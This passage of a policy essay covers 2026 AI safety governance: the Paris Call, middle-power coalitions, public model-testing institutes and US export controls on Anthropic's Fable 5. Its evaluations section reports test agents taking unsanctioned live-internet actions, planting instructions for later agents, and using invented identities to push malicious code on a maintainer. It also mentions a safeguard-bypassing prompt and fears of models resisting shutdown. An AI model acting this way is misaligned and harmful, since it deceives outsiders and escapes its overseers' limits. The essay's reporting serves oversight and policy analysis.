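On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about fifty people, many of whom joined by video. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part. So did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The list of participants included no EU officials, although the Commission enforces the rules that bind both companies in France.

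Governments and companies both signed the Élysée's declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which contains three main commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of human control. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They expect help from existing bodies such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public testing institutes.

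The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Governments recognised that the law needs to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

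Under the third commitment, the signatories will share information and develop early-warning systems. They see value in exchanging reports of serious cyber incidents, failures of control, and "precursor signals", which are events that suggest serious harm may follow. Governments promised confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

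On paper, some of this goes beyond European law. A Commission official has said that the AI Act's rules do not apply while a company is testing a model, but the promise of a shutdown mechanism covers training and internal use. Precursor signals would probably include many near misses, and European rules do not require providers to report most of those. Both points are relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face.

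The wording is looser on commitments that would demand more of companies. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing what it does. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise has little effect in a country that has no such standards. Even in the EU the phrase is a poor fit, because the Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models.

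### Who signed in Paris

The Canadian prime minister's office named six initial state signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Its list, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), also includes ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the same number of countries and companies.

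One official source, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives a different list of signatories. Dated 10 November, it adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. The nine states it lists are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so the Dutch foreign ministry may have copied the list of participants. Alternatively, the three added states may have joined late. The shorter list is safer to use until the British or Japanese government confirms that it signed.

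If that list is right, Britain and Japan took part but did not sign, although the British company Synthesia and the Japanese company Sakana AI did. Remarks by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggest a possible reason. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), she supported more technical exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and spoke of his plans for the G20. He may have wanted to avoid committing to a French text before seeking a wider agreement, but neither government is known to have given a reason for not signing.

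The gaps among the companies are more serious. Google and Meta did not sign, and xAI is not on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading frontier developers, signed, but several of the other signatories do different work. Synthesia makes AI video, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. Bessent's presence brought the US government into the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and none of the participants that Al Bayan named came from China.

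The French AI safety organisation CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. A shared limit might be an agreement not to release any model that can carry out a major cyberattack on its own. Without one, each company decides for itself when a model is dangerous enough to switch off, much as it has since the Seoul summit.

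Macron, by contrast, wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, sharing alerts and making developers responsible. His list of topics is fair, but it does not answer CeSIA's criticism, because signatories can keep those commitments without deciding what level of risk is unacceptable. A better defence would be that OpenAI and Anthropic might not have signed a text with fixed limits. Even so, critics can reasonably question the value of their signatures if the text allows both companies to judge their own conduct.

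### The two texts compared

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Initial signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil-society organisations |
| Obligation | Requests to companies, governments and UN members; not binding | Voluntary commitments by the signatories |
| Verification | Independent evaluators with sufficient access; an institution that would enable verification | Independent evaluation, which developers support "where appropriate"; no body to check whether signatories keep their promises |
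| Trigger for action | Capability thresholds, not yet defined | None |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| Sanctions | None | None |

Most of the Call for Control is about what others should do, but the Paris signatories also made promises of their own. A few are specific enough for an outsider to check, such as whether a public repository and a confidential channel for whistleblowers exist. The promised shutdown mechanisms are harder to check because a company would have to show that they work. The promises also have no deadline, so no signatory can be judged late. Libnanews notes that the Élysée's announcement gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions.

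Far fewer governments support the Paris Call than the Call for Control. Five of its six initial state signatories had already supported the earlier call. France and the companies joined them in the Paris Call, but Germany, Australia and the other thirteen countries from the September list did not. Unlike the proposed treaties against superintelligence, neither text bans or pauses anything.

### Canada's coalitions

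Canada has signed both texts, and its government argues more generally for working in groups like these. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the rules-based international order had gone through "a rupture, not a transition". The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*, which argues for a coalition led by those two countries, summarises his remedy as closer coordination among middle powers against economic coercion. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes Carney as wanting a separate coalition for each issue, "with partners who share enough common ground to act together", rather than a permanent bloc.

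Hague calls such networks "plurilateral", meaning that some states go ahead without waiting for the rest. He recommends them to middle powers alongside reformed international institutions, multilateral agreements on new threats and stronger national capabilities. The Call for Control combines the plurilateral and multilateral approaches, since twenty countries went ahead on their own but want an institution that would need support across the UN.

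Canada's partnerships on AI have so far been modest. In March 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a joint statement with Norway on AI and digital sovereignty. The Norwegian government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026) describes the aim as robust options in AI, including language models suited to Norway's needs. In a speech at Chatham House after the Call for Control, Solomon called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build secure, democratic technology as well as govern it.

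Issue-by-issue coalitions form quickly because nobody has to persuade reluctant countries to join. They also leave countries free to join rival groups. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and Brookings sees such American frameworks as the default where middle powers have not built their own.

### Britain's G20 presidency

Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he used his address to the UN General Assembly to commit Britain to leading the effort. Downing Street repeated the plan on the day of the Paris meeting, Libnanews reports. Burnham wants the G20 to advance international standards and encourage the use of AI on problems such as cancer and dementia.

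The G20 includes both the United States and China, while neither declaration included both. But it works by consensus, so either country can block an agreement. In August, Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) advised Britain to pursue "coalitions of the willing", including during its G20 presidency. Such a coalition could adopt strict rules on testing and incident reporting, but the two countries that matter most would probably stay outside. A global agreement that Trump and the Chinese leadership would both sign might contain little more than the Paris Call.

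Britain could use the presidency both to win a general statement from all members and to get a smaller group to agree to something firmer. It has a respected testing institute but, if the shorter Paris list is right, has signed neither declaration. Staying out may make Britain more acceptable to Washington as a broker, but the countries most willing to act have already begun without it.

### Whether deeper cooperation needs a crisis

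Chatham House's October comment describes the Call for Control as "just a call to action", but also as a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate. The comment also links Britain's search for more control over AI partly to growing fears of an AI crisis. Governments may not accept binding commitments until such a crisis happens.

The events of 2026 give this idea some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and two months later twenty countries cited incidents of this kind when they asked for oversight. The incidents led to a joint statement, but not to binding commitments or to participation by the United States and China. On this reading, a binding agreement would take a much worse incident. But the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before any of these incidents, so a crisis is not always necessary. EU members did, however, have the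 advantage of a shared legislature and court, which the Call's signatories lack.

A crisis could also divide governments. A state that has just suffered an AI-assisted attack might keep its intelligence and defensive tools to itself, or blame the country where the developer is based. Cooperation is more likely if officials already know each other, use the same definition of an incident and trust each other's tests. These preparations require few resources and no American or Chinese consent.

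Britain and Norway took a small step of this kind three days after the Paris meeting. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, sets out plans for the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, to share testing and evaluation methods, as well as knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The two governments also want to find ways for their initiatives to support each other in international forums, which could connect the Call for Control to Britain's G20 plans. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the work depends on available resources.

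The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in the autumn that the government was considering legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents. Such a law could matter more than either declaration because, unlike them, it would oblige companies to file the reports that an international warning system would need.

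## Model testing and safety research by public institutes

Both 2026 declarations call for people outside the companies to evaluate frontier models. A country can employ such people without having a frontier developer of its own. Testing a model takes skilled staff and some computing power, but costs far less than training one. Advocates of this approach therefore see expertise as the most realistic contribution a smaller state can make.

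Independence strengthens the case for testing by middle powers' public institutes. A developer that judges its own model has a commercial reason to release it, and the developer's host government may not want to slow a national champion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can be an honest broker because it is not a product of either AI superpower. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but can build the practical mechanisms to support such treaties. Testing also serves a government's own interests, since knowing what the next model could do to a hospital network gives it some time to prepare.

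However, good tests may be getting more expensive. AISI warned in July that low-budget evaluations can underestimate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model with a large computing budget can try more approaches to a problem, so a tester who can pay for only a few attempts may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

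### How the UK institute tests a model

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT says that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has more than 100 technical staff.

The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI has voluntary agreements with major developers that give it models before deployment. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers also let AISI switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions,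 so that the filters don't distort its measurements of what the model itself can do.

AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Its cyber tests often use a "cyber range", a simulated network in which an AI agent must complete a task such as finding protected data. In AISI's biology and chemistry studies, models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them, according to the government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

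AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before release. The public sees less, because AISI considers some of its methods too sensitive to publish. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which Canada's institute explains the dilemma. Evaluators should be open about the purpose and method of a test, but details of successful attacks on a model could help criminals, and published test questions could end up in developers' training data. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to take some of AISI's conclusions on trust.

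If a result is alarming, AISI can warn ministers, publish what it found or urge the developer to fix the model, but it cannot block the release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* contrasts AISI with a regulator, which could approve or ban a model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements, but that the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards.

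### Two evaluations from 2026

In July 2026 AISI compared a new cyber range with one it already had. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in all, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters disabled. In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which came out in August, the institute disclosed that agents had gone beyond the test in 10 of the runs and taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Anthropic's Mythos 5:

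| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of its tasks. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also influenced each other, because that agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

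In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

The design of the test explains part of the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with safety training would need that instruction. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or whether they thought the scenario was fictional.

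The episode is good evidence that public testing can uncover something important. AISI had never seen a model deceive people in the real world so clearly without specific prompting, and it published the result and named the models. The episode is also evidence that testing can endanger outsiders. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough.

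The institute paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of the work. It also plans an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. A new institute with a dozen staff would need the same precautions to run these tests but would find them much harder to put in place.

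In another 2026 study, AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, governments will have about half a year after a dangerous cyber capability appears in a closed model before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. AISI can also test open-weight models after their release without anyone's permission.

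### The International Network

AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that they dropped "safety" from the name and made the United Kingdom the coordinator after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025.

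Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes test models together, mainly to learn how to test them well. In their first joint exercise, they tested one model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and AISI's Inspect, according to a report by the network. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, in February 2025. It examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

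The third exercise was the largest and tested AI agents. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States among the participants. Singapore led one half, in which the institutes gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether the agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In English, they behaved safely about 40% of the time. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise that used conversations rather than agents, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model that answers safely in conversation may still act unsafely when it has tools.

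The institutes also checked whether other AI models could do the marking. The two models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. If automatic marking is unreliable, smaller states have an advantage, because a test in Kiswahili or Korean needs people who speak the language, and Kenya and South Korea can supply them more easily than a laboratory in San Francisco can.

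Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the other half, on cybersecurity, with two open-source models. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The participants warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and AISI's July 2026 advice about cheap tests suggests their caution was justified. The participants also found that faulty test machines had affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so a government that relied on the raw scores might have underestimated the models.

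The Network completed its first best-practice guide for outside evaluators when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide covers how to choose a test, how to draw out a model's full ability and how to keep results comparable. Such agreement is useful even without legal force, because if Canada and Japan test the same model under different settings, neither can tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model or the method. Governments that want the common evaluation framework of the Paris Call can start from this guide.

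### The institutes compared

The five national institutes below have different homes and have taken on different parts of the joint work:

| | Host at its founding | Part in the third joint exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal innovation department | Translated tasks and reviewed results; analysed cyber tests |
| France | A partnership of existing state bodies, including the cybersecurity agency | Wrote new tasks; varied the test settings; translated tasks and reviewed results |
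| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Checked Singapore's English markings; translated tasks and reviewed results |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Led the tests on data leaks and fraud |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Checked Singapore's markings; varied the test settings; translated tasks and reviewed results; analysed cyber tests |

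Britain's advantage comes partly from funding. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Britain committed an initial £100 million to AISI's predecessor in 2023, while Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years at its launch in 2024.

France's institute has published advice for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends that they first ask what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and then begin with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems, such as a customer-service product built on a model, instead of the model alone. Both approaches suit countries that mostly use foreign AI, because a bank or ministry needs to know whether the product it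 has bought is safe, and testers can study that product without early access.

The five countries' institutes have legal powers similar to those of Britain's. Schwab and colleagues, whose sample includes all six countries, found that almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its results. The EU's AI Office is an exception because the AI Act gives it that power. The Office therefore provides France with some protection, even though France's own institute lacks such powers.

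### LawZero and research outside government

Public institutes do only part of the safety research in these countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI and the Bletchley summit with the growth of a wider British field, which includes the think tank GovAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. Much of this research examines how dangerous existing models are. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, aims to build a different kind of AI.

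Its central idea is "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. Developers train most current models to imitate people and then to produce answers or actions that score well. Bengio and his colleagues worry that a very capable model trained this way may learn to deceive people or resist shutdown when that helps it succeed. They want Scientist AI to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whether or not the answer pleases anyone.

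The design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with a second part that answers questions by weighing those theories. When theories that fit the evidence disagree, the system should report uncertainty instead of confidently choosing one.

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. In AISI's July test, for example, such a guardrail would have had to predict the likely effects of sending the agent's messages to the project's maintainer.

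The approach faces hard problems. The guardrail must predict harm well enough to catch an agent that may be hiding it, which could require a system nearly as capable as the agent and nearly as expensive to train. Someone also has to choose a limit low enough to keep the agent from being dangerous but high enough to leave it useful. Even a successful design would protect people only if frontier developers adopted it or governments required them to. But LawZero can do much of the early research without access to other developers' unreleased models, so it depends less than AISI does on the goodwill of American companies.

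### Losing access

That goodwill proved limited in September 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The institutes of Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea cannot have had it either.

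AISI kept some of its access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access returned after 17 days. In October Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear from his statement whether they included Mythos 5.1.

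The interruption was short, but the reason for it remains. A senior US official told Politico that the United States already had a policy of reviewing every new frontier model first. Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a law to address weaknesses in British AI safeguards. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's report, which lists ten, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers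 would decide how much risk society should accept. The separation makes sense because companies would probably be less open with AISI if it could also punish them.

Such a law would help if a company simply preferred not to cooperate. It would help less with the problem Britain had in September, because the request came from the US government. If American officials told a company to withhold a model and British law required the company to hand it over, the company would probably obey the American officials and delay the British launch. Parliament could keep untested models off the British market, but it could not ensure that AISI saw them early.

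### Whether findings change models

Defenders of voluntary testing reply that an institute does not need legal powers to influence a release. A developer that learns of a serious weakness has its own reasons to fix it, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. Narayan says AISI works directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before a model is widely used. His statement would be weak evidence by itself, because he is a minister describing his own policy.

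In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described improvements they had made to their safeguards after testers from AISI and its American counterpart showed them ways around the existing ones. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but their accounts are more believable because they admit that the safeguards had failed. Neither company, however, said that it had cancelled a release because of what AISI found. A developer might be much less willing to cooperate if a test showed that the only safe choice was to keep a profitable model off the market.

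Testing can also have a slower effect through standards. Hodes (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, expects voluntary commitments to gradually become shared assessments and market expectations that work much like regulation. Britain is trying to speed this up. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, which would include independent assessment of how companies manage risk. AISI is due to publish proposed international technical standards as a basis for discussion, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

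Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, and with steady government support it could become the standard tool. They also want AISI to help set requirements for British firms that check the AI used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service to certify the firms that meet them. AISI is currently a research body and would need a wider mandate to do this. The White House would find it harder to interrupt these checks than early access, because a firm that checks the AI in a British power station can test the product its customer has already bought.

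## Using foreign models: adoption and bargaining for access

Testing a foreign AI product helps a country only if it can keep buying the product. Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, propose a strategy for middle powers based on buying AI and using it well. They argue in their February 2026 paper that these countries were never going to win the race to build frontier models, but can still do better than others at adapting imported frontier AI to their governments and economies.

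### The adoption programme

Leicht and Ball think middle powers start with an advantage over the poorest countries because they have working bureaucracies and industries for AI to transform. They set out four problems for governments and admit that none has a comfortable answer. A government needs contracts, technical arrangements and institutions that guarantee long-term access to foreign models. It has to reshape the public sector so that AI can change how ministries work. It has to find a bottleneck, a point in the AI economy that other countries can't easily bypass, and earn enough from it to keep public finances sound. It also has to support its citizens when income moves from wages to profits, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI.

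Leicht has his own suggestions for the last two problems. A model may design a cancer drug, but someone still has to run the trials and build the factory, and European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at such work. He wants governments to screen foreign purchases of these firms and help factories modernise so they can work closely with frontier models. For workers, he favours flexible labour markets and subsidies for junior jobs. He would pay for the transition through corporate income tax rather than a tax on AI use, which would discourage adoption. He still expects a revenue crisis and sees no clean solution to it.

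The safety case for adoption is strongest in cybersecurity. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects criminals and hostile states to get near-frontier AI by stealing models, bypassing their safeguards or downloading open ones. A hospital that defends itself with a much weaker model would then be at a disadvantage. AI-written regulatory filings and legal challenges could also overwhelm public offices if their staff had only older tools to process them.

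*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian doctrine for cyber defence, describes what defensive adoption might involve. It assumes that most nations face more attacks than they can handle, as Estonia has since 2007. It therefore recommends that a country choose which services must not fail, raise basic security everywhere and automate its defences so that they respond as fast as the attacks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) proposes adding international cooperation, with the existing network of AI institutes sharing information about threats and supporting rapid-response teams that work across borders.

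It is uncertain how much of this requires the best model. Leicht's examples of small advantages that matter come from high-frequency trading and AI development, where companies pay heavily for them. A tax office that answers letters has no competitor to beat, and last year's model may serve it well. Leicht concedes that not every use will need the best AI, but he thinks the odds that at least security and some industries will need it are high enough that a responsible government shouldn't give up frontier access.

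### What an import deal should contain

Most countries now import AI in ways that Leicht considers unreliable. They download open-weight models, buy consumer subscriptions, or connect their software to a developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). Open models tend to lag behind the frontier, and their developers may stop publishing them. API customers depend on young companies that still change their prices and products often.

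Leicht would put a government agreement above these individual purchases. It would specify what the developer supplies to the state and set minimum guarantees for private firms. OpenAI's Stargate deals with individual countries are an early form, but most are too small to supply an entire economy. He thought the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal came closer before it stalled. The agreements should deal with three levels of risk:

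| Risk | Leicht's comparison | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rise or service gets worse | A predatory software company | Software that lets users switch models; data centres that are not tied to one developer |
| The exporter restricts supply | The oil cartel OPEC | Computing providers in several countries; some domestic capacity |
| The exporter cuts off access | Russia | Secure domestic data centres for national-security uses; an allied developer, behind the frontier, as a fallback |

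The second risk exists because nobody can stockpile AI. Each answer uses computing power when a user asks for it, and in a shortage an American company might put its own training runs or domestic customers first. Leicht thinks full protection against the third risk would cost too much, because a country that ran its whole economy on inferior home-built AI would be poor long before any cut-off came.

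Leicht would accept a developer such as Mistral as a shared European fallback, provided that governments don't force businesses to use it. *Beware the Permanent Periphery* explains how protection could spread. A manufacturer that must buy a weaker domestic model becomes less competitive, so the government has to protect the manufacturer too, and then its suppliers. South Korea and Taiwan successfully protected young industries, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. Europe has an ageing population and would be competing with a faster-growing United States.

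One objection is that adoption creates the dependence that the import deals are meant to manage. A country that has rebuilt its hospitals and tax system around an American model would lose more if its access were cut off than a country that had never adopted one. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a cut-off could happen.

### The Fable 5 order

On 13 May, Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. Access had already begun to narrow. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to a closed group under its Project Glasswing programme. According to Leicht, the first recipients included no firm or government outside the United States, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to widen access. An executive order later gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up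 to 30 days before release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5, which had a more limited release, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Three days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not verify its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

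Amazon researchers had found a prompt that got round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted senior officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

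The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

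The harder legal question is whether anything was exported. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau wrote that potential access to a technology was not in itself a release. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers and so extract some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument too, because the rules don't treat releasing compiled software as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

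Members of Congress questioned the department's authority in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and a company then sued over the order on 23 June. Neither delayed the shutdown, which took effect the day the order arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

### How allies reacted and how access returned

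Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella, who belong to rival French parties, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands all called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported that politicians and other public figures in Britain and Canada described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published within three days of the order, treated it as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

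Cyber defenders objected for practical reasons. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the controls, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Businesses had to find which internal tools sent requests to Fable, sometimes automatically, and redirect those requests to another model.

On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). Commerce lifted those on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After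 U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations in Project Glasswing.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration. OpenAI had also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

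The order is strong evidence that allies can lose access to a model because of a dispute in which they have no part. A contract between, say, the Canadian government and Anthropic would not have protected Canada's access, because Anthropic had to obey American law. The order is weak evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce an ally, since it made no demand of any foreign government.

American customers also lost Fable, so Anthropic and its business customers had strong reasons to press for a quick end to the order. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* reports Ball's reading that the order covered all non-Americans, including those living in the United States, and suggests that users might have to prove their citizenship. If developers build such checks, a future order could leave American customers unaffected and might last much longer.

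Leicht's remedies would have helped to different degrees. A ministry whose software could switch models would have moved to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's product and lost some performance. A secure domestic data centre with its own copy of Fable could have kept running for a time, but Washington would have had a stronger legal case for blocking that arrangement in the first place. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology.

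### Davidson's first stage: keeping leverage

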